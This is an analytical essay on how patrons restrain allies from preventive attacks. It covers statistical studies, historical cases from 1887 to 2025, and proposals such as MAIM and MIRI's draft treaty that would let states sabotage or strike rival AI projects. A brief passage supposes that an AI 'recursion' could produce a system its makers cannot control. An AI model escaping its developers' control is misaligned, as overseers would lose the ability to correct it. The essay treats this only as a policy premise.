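The most successful restraint leaves little for studies to count, because it happens privately, before any crisis begins. Suppose ten allies want to attack someone, and their patrons talk six of them out of it in this way. The other four each end up in a crisis, and one of them gives way. The patrons have stopped seven of the ten attacks, but a list of crises shows one success in four, because it includes only the most determined allies.

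States also do not acquire allies at random. A state that expects a war has more reason to look for an ally, so allied states might fight more often even if their alliances had no effect. The opposite bias is also possible, since a patron may refuse a treaty to a reckless government or attach conditions, as Dulles did with Chiang Kai-shek. If an alliance deters hesitant challengers, the crises its members still face will involve unusually determined opponents.

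Researchers deal with some of this by comparing states that are alike in other ways, such as their strength relative to the opponent. Some also use a two-stage model. The first stage estimates which pairs of states have a crisis, and the second estimates how a state responds, with a correction based on the first. The correction is most reliable when researchers can find a factor that affects whether a crisis starts but not how states behave during it, and few factors meet that condition.

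### A model of an ally's advice

Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds model how restraint might work in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014). A challenger makes a demand of a target, and the target's ally advises it to concede or resist. The target then decides, knowing it may lose the alliance if it ignores the advice.

In a simplified version, the challenger demands a share *x* of something worth 1. If the target concedes, it keeps 1 − *x*. Let *w* be what the target expects to get from fighting, after costs, and *v* what the alliance is worth to it. A target with no alliance to lose resists when *w* is greater than 1 − *x*. A target whose ally advises concession, and would leave if ignored, resists only when *w* − *v* is greater than 1 − *x*.

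Suppose the challenger demands half, and the target expects 0.6 from a war. With no alliance at stake, the target fights, because conceding would leave it with only 0.5. If it would lose an alliance worth 0.2 by fighting against its ally's advice, war brings only 0.4, so it concedes. If the alliance is worth just 0.05, war still brings 0.55, so it fights. An ally's advice therefore has the most effect on a state that would find the alliance hard to replace.

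The same alliance can also embolden the target. If the ally advises resistance and promises troops, *w* rises and the target becomes less willing to concede. The alliance's effect depends on what the ally wants in that crisis.

Restraint also leaves the target worse off. A challenger that knows the target's ally is urging it to concede can demand more without starting a war, up to 0.6 instead of 0.4 in the example. A weaker ally therefore has good reason to resent such advice even when it complies.

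Fang, Johnson and Leeds tested the argument on militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Targets that depended heavily on an alliance resisted militarily less often. This fits the model, but records of disputes rarely include what an ally advised in private. A target with a strong ally might also resist less because it faces smaller demands or leaves the fighting to the ally.

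Hwang regards this test as preliminary. It did not separate the effect of having a powerful ally from the effect of having an alliance at all. Many disputes are also too minor to require a response, so they may be weak evidence of how a state behaves when war is close.

### Hwang's test on international crises

Hwang therefore used a dataset of international crises, in which a government faces a threat to something it values highly, has little time to respond and sees a high risk of fighting. The main sample has 792 observations from 1918 to 2016, each recording how one state responded to one crisis. In 504 of them the state had a defence pact, and in 200 it was a weaker state allied with a major power.

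The study estimates the probability that a state's main response was military. One model uses all 792 observations, and the other applies the two-stage correction to 651 observations from 1918 to 2011.

| The state's alliances | Military response, 792 observations | Military response, 651 observations with correction |
|---|---|---|
| No defence pact | 60.8% | 56.1% |
| Defence pact, but not as a major power's weaker ally | 53.5% | 50.1% |
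| Defence pact as a major power's weaker ally | 46.4% | 39.8% |

Hwang reports that the link to a major power lowers the probability by 13.1 per cent in the first model and 20.5 per cent in the second. These are relative changes, equal to falls of about 7 and 10 percentage points. The size of the difference is very uncertain. In the second model, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 39.6 to 60.6 per cent for states with an ordinary pact and from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent for the allies of major powers. A real difference can exist despite that much overlap.

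The result also depends on the method. In the simpler models without the correction, a major-power ally has no statistically significant effect beyond that of a defence pact, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the corrected model that includes both factors, the pattern reverses, with a significant effect for the major-power ally but not for the pact alone. When Hwang looks only at states that have pacts, the major-power effect in the corrected model is significant only at a looser threshold than usual.

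The correction may not make the second result more reliable. The correction term was not significant, so the data showed no clear sign of the bias it was meant to remove. To make the correction, Hwang also uses whether the two opponents had a security agreement with each other to predict whether a crisis would start, and assumes that the agreement did not affect their responses. But two states with such an agreement might well treat each other more gently in a crisis too. The samples also differ, since the smaller one leaves out repeat crises between the same states in the same year and pairs of distant states that include no major power.

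Another problem with the comparison is that Hwang counts a state as a major power's ally only if it is not a major power itself, so the group with ordinary pacts includes the United States, the Soviet Union and other major powers that had pacts. Major powers may be readier to use force because they are strong and have interests in many places. Hwang controls for the balance of power between the two opponents, which should remove some of this difference but probably not all of it.

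The effect is also detectable only during the Cold War. Hwang attributes this to a lack of alternatives, since a state that quarrelled with one superpower could turn only to the other, and infers that patrons have had less leverage since 1990. This is plausible and fits the argument that an ally with another potential protector is hard to restrain. But the Cold War model has 277 observations, while the models for 1918–45 and 1991–2011 have 88 and 63. The estimates for those two periods are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the Cold War one, so it remains unclear whether restraint has weakened since 1990.

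Finally, Hwang's measure records only whether a state responded militarily, not how much force it used. It counts threats and displays of force along with actual attacks. Hwang cites South Korea's moderated response to the shelling of Yeonpyeong as an example of restraint, but the measure would miss that restraint because South Korea had already fired back.

### Promises that embolden

Other studies examine what the treaties promise. Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* (2011) sorts 319 alliance commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and conditions. Compellent commitments support a member that wants to force an opponent to change the status quo, while deterrent commitments support a member only in defending it.

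In an unconditional compellent commitment, a state promises to help its ally no matter who starts the war, as Germany and Italy promised each other in the Pact of Steel of 1939. In a conditional one, the allies tell the opponent how to avoid an attack, as Britain and France did in 1832 when they demanded that Dutch troops leave Belgium.

A conditional deterrent commitment promises help only if an outsider attacks, while an unconditional one also covers a member that strikes first to head off a threat. Britain's August 1939 agreement with Poland was unconditional. Benson separately classifies treaties that leave an ally room to stay out of a war, such as the American treaty with Taiwan.

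States with an unconditional compellent alliance were about three and a half times as likely to start disputes as states with no alliance. Their predicted chance of starting one with a particular opponent in a given year was 2.2 per cent, compared with 0.63 per cent. Only about a tenth of the commitments were of this type. The difference is also weak evidence that alliances cause aggression, because governments that already want a war have good reason to sign such treaties. Benson acknowledges that this sort of selection may confound the analysis.

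Benson also found that outsiders were 18 per cent less likely to start disputes against members of conditional deterrent alliances, with the predicted chance falling from 0.63 to 0.52 per cent. This is evidence that such treaties deter enemies, but it does not measure whether they restrain allies.

Treaties that allow a member to strike first seem to have worked badly even as deterrents. Outsiders were 25 per cent more likely to start a dispute with a state that had one. Benson suggests that a rival expecting an attack has more reason to attack first. But governments may also sign such treaties when war is already close, and Benson's data cannot separate the two explanations.

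Testing whether deterrent promises embolden the states that receive them requires looking at disputes those states start. Johnson and Leeds (2011) did this for defence pacts in general and found no sign of emboldenment. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, objected that their study mixed treaties written to restrain an ally with treaties that give it a free hand. They expected a free hand to embolden only revisionist states, meaning those that had publicly said they wanted to change the existing situation, for instance by taking territory.

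In the raw counts, revisionist states that held an unconditional deterrent commitment against their opponent in a given year started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases, or 69 per cent. Without one, they did so in 1,505 of 3,067 cases, or 49 per cent. States that were not revisionist almost never started a dispute, whatever alliance commitments they had.

Benson and colleagues call the effect on revisionist states "dramatic" after controlling for other factors, but their table of predicted probabilities shows almost no effect. The predicted chance of starting a dispute is 32.1 per cent without an alliance, 32.5 per cent with an unconditional commitment and 32.2 per cent with a conditional one.

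The table seems to understate the paper's result. Its figures exactly match those produced by adding together effects calculated for an average state. That method is not valid in this kind of model, because the size of an effect depends on the starting probability. Applying the model's coefficients to the first figure instead indicates substantial emboldenment, with probabilities of about 47 per cent under an unconditional commitment and 35 per cent under a conditional one.

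Putting conditions in a treaty seems to have avoided most of the emboldening effect of an unconditional promise, but it does not appear to have made revisionist states more peaceful than they would have been with no treaty. This fits the crisis of 1887–88, when Bismarck restrained Vienna by refusing to widen a conditional promise. The wording gave him grounds to refuse, but the restraint still depended on his decision to do so.

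The data have two limitations. States counted as revisionist started disputes in half of those cases, a rate so high that the measure of revisionism may partly reflect the disputes it is supposed to predict. Many of the unconditional deterrent treaties also date from the Second World War or the years just after it, when the Soviet Union signed several against a revived Germany, so the 159 cases come from a small number of unusual treaties.

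### How rarely allies entrap the United States

An emboldened ally may bargain harder without dragging its patron into a war. Benson and colleagues cite a model by Amy Yuen (2009) in which the expectation of help makes a state more demanding but has little or no effect on the probability of war. The patron can also stay out if the ally does attack.

Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entanglement from entrapment, which many writers blur. An alliance entangles a state when it brings the state into a conflict it would rather avoid. Entrapment is the narrower case in which the ally causes this by adopting a risky or aggressive policy that the treaty does not cover. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments foresee the danger and write limits into their treaties. A patron can then refuse to help an attacker without breaking its word.

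Beckley finds that alliances have rarely drawn the United States into conflicts, which supports Kim. In a shorter article based on the study, he writes that Americans tend to blame allies for misadventures with domestic causes.

Counting conflicts gives a small war the same weight as a large one. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who broadly accepted Beckley's finding but called Vietnam "a pretty big exception". If an alliance contributed to even one war on that scale, a patron could reasonably fear entrapment, even though it seldom happens.

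The finding is also about a country that was far stronger than its allies and could usually disappoint them without much risk to itself, unlike Germany in July 1914.

### What the numbers can say about preventive attacks

None of these studies examines preventive attacks separately. The datasets record who threatened or used force, and sometimes what a state said it wanted, but not whether it feared that its rival would be harder to stop later. Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor would count as one use of force among many.

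The studies also leave out some of the most relevant relationships. Israel and the United States have never signed a mutual defence treaty, so a study limited to formal pacts would probably not count the United States as Israel's ally when Israel attacked reactors in 1981 and 2007. Britain and France were major powers in 1956, so Hwang's main variable does not cover American pressure on them at Suez. Of the relationships in the earlier sections, only those with South Korea and Taiwan clearly fit that variable.

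Most of the crises in the data also began differently from a preventive attack. In 526 of Hwang's 792 observations, the opponent had set off the crisis with a military act or threat. In Fang, Johnson and Leeds's model, the state being restrained is responding to a demand. A government planning a preventive attack has usually received no demand, and it can choose when the crisis starts.

The simplified model leaves out the value *s* that the ally places on the present situation and the loss *d* it expects if it waits while its rival grows stronger. With these included, attacking against the patron's advice is worth *w* − *v*, and waiting is worth *s* − *d*. The ally holds back only if *v* is greater than *w* − *s* + *d*, so the alliance has to be worth more to restrain an ally that expects to lose more by waiting.

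The statistical studies are mainly evidence about *v*, because they examine the patron's strength and the terms of its promise. They give some reason to expect that a state dependent on a powerful patron will be more careful, and that a promise covering a first strike will make a dissatisfied ally bolder. They do not measure *d*, so a restraining effect of 7 or 10 percentage points in ordinary crises cannot be applied to an ally that believes it will soon lose its chance to attack.

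## What separates restraint that held from restraint that failed

The statistical studies cannot isolate preventive attacks, but the historical cases include several. The table lists twenty attempts at restraint. "Stopped" means only that the ally did not attack while its patron or partner objected. The ally often had other reasons to hold back.

| Episode | What the ally wanted to do | Levers used | Result | How long restraint lasted |
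|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary, 1887–88 | Attack Russia before it finished arming | Refusal to join, publication of the treaty | Stopped | Until 1914 |
| Austria-Hungary, 1912–13 | Attack Serbia | Refusal of support | Stopped | Until July 1914 |
| Austria-Hungary, late July 1914 | Continue its war on Serbia | Late appeals for mediation | Went ahead | – |
| Britain, 1951 | Seize the Abadan refinery | Early objections, mediation | Stopped | Two years, until a covert coup |
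| South Korea, 1953–54 | Restart the war to unify Korea | Treaty, aid, operational control, threat to cut supplies | Stopped | For good |
| United States, 1954 | Intervene at Dien Bien Phu | British refusal to take part | Stopped | Until the garrison fell |
| Taiwan, 1954–65 | Invade the mainland | Consent clause, withheld ships and bombers, small drops, postponed answers | Stopped | For good |
| Britain and France, July–October 1956 | Seize the Suez Canal | Letters, negotiations | Delayed | Three months |
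| Britain and France, November 1956 | Occupy the canal zone | Withheld credit and oil | Halted midway | For good |
| Taiwan, 1963–64 | Raid China's nuclear sites | Withheld transport, joint study | Stopped | Until China had tested a bomb |
| Egypt, May 1967 | Bomb Israel | Soviet and American messages | Stopped | Nine days, until Israel attacked |
| Israel, May–June 1967 | Attack Egypt | Warning, naval plan | Delayed | About a week |
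| South Korea, 1968 | Retaliate for the Blue House raid | Aid, promise to consult, threat to withdraw troops, work through generals | Stopped | No open attack followed |
| Israel, October 1973 | Pre-empt Egypt and Syria | Expected loss of American help | Stopped | Hours, until they attacked |
| Israel, 1981 | Destroy the Osirak reactor | Limits on the use of American weapons | Went ahead | – |
| Israel, 1991 | Retaliate for Iraqi missiles | Withheld codes, Patriots, Scud hunt, stalling | Stopped | Until the war ended |
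| Israel, 2007 | Destroy a Syrian reactor | Offer of diplomacy | Went ahead | – |
| Israel, 2008–25 | Destroy Iran's nuclear sites | Withheld bombs and overflight, sabotage, sanctions, negotiated limits | Delayed | About 17 years |
| South Korea, 2010 | Retaliate with aircraft and artillery | Telephone calls | Scaled down | Seoul soon promised air strikes next time |
| Israel, June 2025 | Continue bombing Iran | Public demand to stop | Halted midway | Eight months |

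Pressman counts restraint as a success if the ally drops its plan, modifies it or accepts a substitute. By that test, the patron or partner succeeded in more than half of these attempts. The record is worse for the five plans that were mainly preventive. The planned attacks on Russia in 1887–88 and on China's nuclear sites never happened, but Israel struck Osirak and the Syrian reactor, and it struck Iran after a long delay.

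Israel accounts for seven rows, and the United States did most of the restraining, so some of the patterns may apply only to those two countries. Pressman's list of American attempts to restrain Israel adds a small operation in Lebanon in 1977, where Washington succeeded, and the invasion of Lebanon in 1982, where it failed.

### Help the ally could not do without

An ally that needs its patron's ships, aircraft or money should be easier to stop. Chiang Kai-shek's plan to invade the mainland fits this explanation best. Washington would not supply the landing ships and bombers he lacked, and he never invaded.

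Israel's cases are useful to compare because the ally and the patron stay the same. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when it needed nothing further from Washington. It held back for weeks in 1991, when it needed American identification codes to strike Iraq, and for years over Iran's buried plant, for which it needed heavy American bombs.

Egypt in May 1967 fits the explanation worst. Its aircraft were ready, and if Oren's account is right, Nasser still called them off. But he would have needed Soviet protection if the United States had joined the war. Austria-Hungary could have crossed the Russian border without German help but could not expect to win. Golda Meir had the aircraft for a first strike in 1973 but feared losing American help in the war that followed. The explanation therefore works better if it includes the help an ally will need after the first day.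 A patron has the least help to withhold when its ally expects to finish the attack in one night and does not expect a war to follow.

The ally also has to know that it needs the patron's help. Britain depended on American credit just as much in September 1956 as in November, but in September Macmillan assumed he would get it.

### A united patron that uses its power

Pressman's theory predicts that restraint works when the patron's leaders agree and use its resources. American pressure on Britain in November 1956 fits the theory best. South Korea in 2010 fits worst, because Obama and his officials agreed but did little more than make phone calls, yet Seoul still kept its aircraft out of the fight.

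Disagreement inside the patron's government seems to do harm mainly by giving the ally conflicting answers. In July 1914 Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise while Bethmann Hollweg urged it to accept mediation. In 1967 the head of the Mossad returned from Washington believing the Americans would not object to war. Bismarck's generals also wanted to fight, but he made sure Vienna understood who spoke for Germany.

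The planned raid on China's nuclear sites fits this explanation poorly. It lapsed largely because American officials doubted it would work, not because they were united against it. Their doubts had the same effect as a firm policy of restraint, but a patron may not have such doubts about the next proposed attack.

### Survival and secrecy

The danger a government believes it faces is a poor guide to what it will do, because danger makes an attack more attractive but also makes losing the patron more frightening. Osirak best fits the expectation that a government fearing for its survival will be the hardest to restrain. Menachem Begin feared an Iraqi bomb and attacked at the risk of a quarrel with his main arms supplier. Israel in October 1973 fits worst, since Meir turned down a first strike even though two armies were hours from attacking. Leaders also exaggerate the danger, as Macmillan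 did over the Suez Canal, which Britain could do without for months.

Secrecy more clearly weakens restraint. The collusion at Sèvres is the strongest example, because it denied Washington the chance to threaten Britain over a specific plan in the days before the attack. Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor fits this pattern least, since Ehud Olmert had told George W. Bush about the reactor and even asked him to bomb it.

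How much an ally can hide depends largely on how much help it needs. Chiang Ching-kuo had to describe his raid on the nuclear sites to the Americans because he wanted them to provide the transport. The South Korean raiders of 1967 needed almost nothing from the Americans, so their defence minister did not need to tell Washington. Secrecy therefore explains less on its own than it first seems to.

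### Another way to meet the danger

The Gulf War is the best case for offering an ally a substitute for attacking. Patriot missiles and the hunt for Scud launchers helped keep Israel out of the war for six weeks, although neither worked well. Austria-Hungary in 1887–88 fits this pattern worst, because it held back even though Bismarck offered it little beyond advice to arm. A substitute can also fail, as in 2007, when Israel rejected Bush's diplomatic plan for Syria's reactor and bombed it.

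Substitutes mostly delay an attack, and they stop working when the ally loses faith in them. Johnson's naval plan lasted about a week in 1967. A patron may also be tempted to offer a smaller version of the attack. An editor's note to the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1968) reports that American officials considered "raids, sabotage or other activities across the border" into North Korea that May. They thought these might deter the North or provide a "safety-valve for pent up ROK [South Korean] frustration". Kennedy's 20-man drops into China served a similar purpose at less risk.

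Of the five explanations, the ally's need for help accounts for the most rows in the table. A patron can also assess that need in advance by listing what the attack and its aftermath would require. An ally's fear and its faith in a substitute are much harder to judge from outside.

### Was the ally bluffing?

A patron deserves no credit for stopping an attack that its ally never meant to make. Rhee and Park both had reason to sound more warlike than they were. Rhee obtained a treaty, an army and aid while threatening to march north, and Park asked for a great deal of equipment after the Blue House raid.

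American records alone cannot show whether these leaders meant to attack or were bluffing, because they mostly preserve what the leaders told Americans, the audience a bluffer would want to convince. The ally's own archives would be better evidence. Dated orders to named units would show a real intention to attack, as would records of fuel and ammunition moved forward, or minutes of leaders discussing what to do if the patron refused. A private diary would help too. Hidden preparations also suggest a serious plan, since a bluffer would want the patron to notice them.

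The evidence that Chiang wanted to attack the mainland is fairly strong. Zheng writes in *Introduction to the 1962 Diary* that Chiang's enthusiasm for a counteroffensive reached a new height that year, when he saw the mainland's economic disaster as a historic opportunity. Taiwanese government papers described in History News Network's *Taiwan's plan to take back mainland* show that he kept preparing after Washington objected.

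According to the encyclopedia article *Project National Glory*, Chiang Kai-shek's planners estimated that a landing would take 270,000 troops, about a third of Taiwan's mobilised strength, and would result in 50,000 casualties. They expected Chinese reinforcements to arrive five days before the landing. Even the first phase needed more ships and aircraft than Taiwan had, and the planners never worked out the later phases in detail because those depended on unrest in China.

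Chiang probably meant to invade if he got American transport and the mainland rose up. Some historians doubt he was serious, since no major offensive ever began, but he would hardly have needed casualty estimates or a secret planning staff if he only wanted aid. The American refusal to provide transport therefore mattered, though the uprising might never have happened.

The evidence that Park intended a strike is weaker. In Ostermann and Person, Kang In-deok recalls that the defence minister and the air force chief both thought South Korea could not bomb the North, although the division commanders at the front wanted to retaliate. An air force order from late January 1968 or a record of bombs issued to squadrons would be good evidence of Park's intent, but if Kang is right, neither is likely to exist.

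South Korean officials also tried to influence what Americans believed. Vance told Johnson they had instructed the one captured commando to say he had come to kill the American ambassador, to put pressure on Washington (State Department notes of their meeting). The story had some basis, since Kang says the North's original plan had included the American embassy among five targets.

South Korea's secret raids pass the test of concealment much better than Park's threats do. Park was probably serious about small attacks but not ready for a large one, so the Vance mission may have restrained him from an air strike he could not yet carry out. The mission might still have mattered later if he had received the F-4 fighter-bombers he wanted.

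### What restraint costs

Allies remember being held back, and they can see a patron's reassurance to their adversary as a betrayal. In February 1968 a South Korean foreign ministry official told the American embassy that his government hoped Vance would not let it down, and cited the "failure" of Walter Robertson's 1953 visit, according to a State Department telegram. Americans had regarded that visit as a success. Chiang reacted badly in 1962 when the press reported that an American ambassador had told China the United States would not support an invasion. *U.S. Policy Toward Republic of China(Taiwan) Return to Mianland in Early 1960s* adds that a message from Kennedy urging him not to act made him even unhappier.

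Paying an angry ally may also encourage it to get angry again. The Harvard Crimson's *No Bargain* complained in 1968 that Johnson had spent $100 million to pacify another of America's "finicky Asian allies". Vance had a practical case for more aid, since about 85 per cent of the regular military programme went on maintaining South Korea's existing forces. But even a patron that chooses its aid carefully pays more than it would have paid a quiet ally.

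Restraint does the most serious harm when it leads an ally to try to do without its patron. The United States had to restrain South Korea and Taiwan a second time when they started nuclear weapons programmes, although the earlier restraint was probably not South Korea's main reason for starting one. A patron that withholds something an ally wants also gives the ally a reason to make its own.

### Does restraint invite further attacks?

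A patron that holds back an ally under attack may encourage the attacker. Grygiel (2024) argued this in *Biden's Escalation Fears Have Dangerous Consequences*, published in Foreign Policy after Iran attacked Israel in April 2024. President Joe Biden had urged Netanyahu to "take the win" because Israel and its partners had intercepted almost all the missiles and drones Iran fired.

Grygiel argues that such advice makes aggression less risky. The attacker learns that any fighting will take place on its victim's territory, and a successful defence makes punishment seem less likely the next time. Grygiel estimates that the attack cost Iran about $100 million and that stopping it cost roughly $1 billion, so an attacker could exhaust a defender that never hits back. Grygiel also thinks China would draw conclusions about Taiwan.

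American intelligence agencies saw something similar in Korea in May 1968. In the Office of the Historian's estimate, they judged that North Korea probably knew about American pressure on South Korea and felt "reasonably safe" in creating border incidents and carrying out terrorist attacks. Attacks near the border had intensified since mid-April. The following winter, the American commander in the Pacific reported a new surge of guerrilla activity and a greater chance that South Korea would act alone (McCain, in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, Pacific (McCain)*).

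But the same estimate dates the North's campaign to 1966, well before Vance went to Seoul, and says that the war in Vietnam had also made Pyongyang more confident. In its assessment, the main short-term danger was large-scale South Korean retaliation, because the North would probably respond with similar force. Vance had found no evidence that the South's own raids had chastened Kim Il-sung.

The Iranian example has a similar weakness. DePetris (2024), in *Why Iran's unprecedented strike on Israel could start an escalation spiral*, points out that Iran attacked after Israel bombed an Iranian diplomatic building in Damascus. Because Iran was retaliating, its attack is poor evidence that Israeli restraint had emboldened it. Israel replied on 19 April with what Good Authority described as a limited strike on an air base near Isfahan. Iran attacked again in October, Israel replied more heavily,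 and the two were at war the following June, so neither reply ended the exchange.

Restraining an ally may invite more small attacks but make a large war less likely. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, which tests a game-theoretic model on disputes started against members of defensive alliances, finds that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes but also make escalation less likely, because an ally unsure of support tends to make concessions instead of risking war. This supports Grygiel's argument that restraint can bring more provocations, but contradicts the claim that those provocations are more likely to grow into a wider war. However, the study infers reliability from recent shifts in military power and does not observe patrons telling their allies to hold back.

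Grygiel writes about allies that an enemy has already attacked. When an ally is considering a preventive attack, the equivalent worry is that the rival will keep building its weapon if it expects the patron to hold the ally back. Iran kept enriching uranium while Washington was restraining Israel. But Iraq began a more determined secret programme after Israel bombed Osirak.

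## Who might strike an AI project, and what help they would need

Israel bombed Osirak because Menachem Begin feared what Iraq would do with the reactor's plutonium. Some writers on AI expect governments to fear a rival's AI project in much the same way. An AI project is a state's or company's effort to build much more capable AI, including its data centres, staff and models. These writers worry most about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of mental work.

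In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He wrote that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

### Why a government might not wait

The best-known argument that states would attack each other's AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance.

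*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if only one state had AI that surpassed human scientists and engineers, that state could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to defeat their nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promise to use AI peacefully. It might pull ahead suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage can only grow.

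A recursion might also produce a system that its makers cannot control. This danger does not depend on who owns the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to alarm even the owner's allies. A hawkish coalition member might therefore want to stop an ally's project as well as a rival's.

Both fears make waiting look risky, but estimates of the time available differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. A patron would then have little more time to restrain its ally than when an enemy attack seems imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are of months to years, which would leave the patron time to dispute the evidence and offer alternatives.

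Other critics doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead at all. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that American and Chinese AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

Leaders would have to choose between these forecasts without a past case to check them against. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make preventive war over AI more likely. The likelihood depends largely on whether leaders believe AI will transform the balance of power. A patron trying to hold back an ally may therefore spend as much time arguing about the technology as about the war.

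The same beliefs can also support cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if artificial superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race to build it risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but needs confidence that the other will comply.

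### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning the temptation to attack into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would discourage rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to achieve it. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the possible attacks range from cyber operations against data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Under MAIM, states would also be expected to explain what would provoke them, allow some inspection of their projects, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

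Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the most serious criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND. They argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival, because it would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or carried on and was attacked. They also warn that states with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early.

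Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not end a rival's programme. It could steer the rival away from especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and make it spend money on protection. They attribute the risk of mistaken attacks to the AI race, which would exist without their scheme. Their answer is convincing when a threat covers only one method, because the rival can comply and keep the rest of its programme, but it is weaker when the threat covers the whole project. They would also treat a rival that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate as openly belligerent, although a government might harden a project simply because it fears attack.

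Under MAIM, each state judges for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Most of the resulting attacks would be preventive, since the rival would not be about to attack, although Hendrycks and Khoja call them pre-emptive.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has written the most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban the largest training runs, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This would be an enforcement coalition, a group of states that agree to limit AI development and act against those who break the limits.

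Article XII of the draft agreement allows a member to take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is developing or deploying ASI in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target may be inside or outside the coalition. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

The article requires no vote or prior permission, so a member may act alone on its own reading of the evidence. Others in the coalition could easily dispute that reading, since members could look at the same training run and disagree about whether it was a step towards ASI. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts threats over AI with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise the attack that would trigger a response.

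The draft allows an attack only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop.

An Executive Council reviews each attack for compliance with these limits. If it finds that the attack broke them, it can require the attacker to accept more monitoring of its AI work or give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. But MIRI's *Summary* explains that the Council works by unanimous consensus and would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either could presumably block a finding against itself.

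The draft also makes it harder for other members to prevent an attack. Members agree not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or impose sanctions over it. According to the summary, Article I requires them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against ASI development by outsiders. A patron that closed its airspace to an attacking ally would have to argue that the attack was unreasonable, or risk breaking the treaty. The 1954 notes between Washington and Taipei, by contrast, made an attack depend on American agreement.

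A suspected member would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could also order an inspection, and the member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope these short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before they attack, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The deadlines would help less against a project outside the coalition, whose government would not have agreed to them.

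MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why the draft is so permissive. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one against Nazi Germany, and says such coalitions exist to defeat a threat, not to deter it. Some powerful actors may want ASI too much for threats to stop them. On that view, the main danger is that members will do too little, so the draft focuses on permitting action.

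MIRI also proposes means of enforcement other than force. It argues in a separate post that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could prevent ASI development even if some countries refused to join. If that worked, fewer projects outside the coalition would get far enough that a member might want to bomb them.

### Plans for middle powers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a coalition that could start without either superpower. It would begin work once its members represented at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would agree in advance which kinds of AI research to penalise, and would jointly respond with export controls, sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation.

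Under the plan, members would also regard the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack, and in extreme cases could claim a right to use force in self-defence. Agreed thresholds might discourage a member from attacking early, because doing so would break with a common policy. But the plan would let each member exercise that right without a collective vote.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht objects that the plan would have middle powers threaten to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. He also sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. If the target were an American project, a middle power allied with the United States would be threatening its own patron. The United States would then be defending itself rather than, as in the usual case, restraining an ally from attacking a third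 country.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

None of these proposals has a rule for restraining a member before it attacks. MIRI's draft has the most developed procedure, but it does not require a member to wait for the Council's review before attacking.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

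No enforcement coalition exists. Scher and colleagues (2026) published their proposal for an agreement in conference proceedings in July, and still wrote that the political will for it was lacking.

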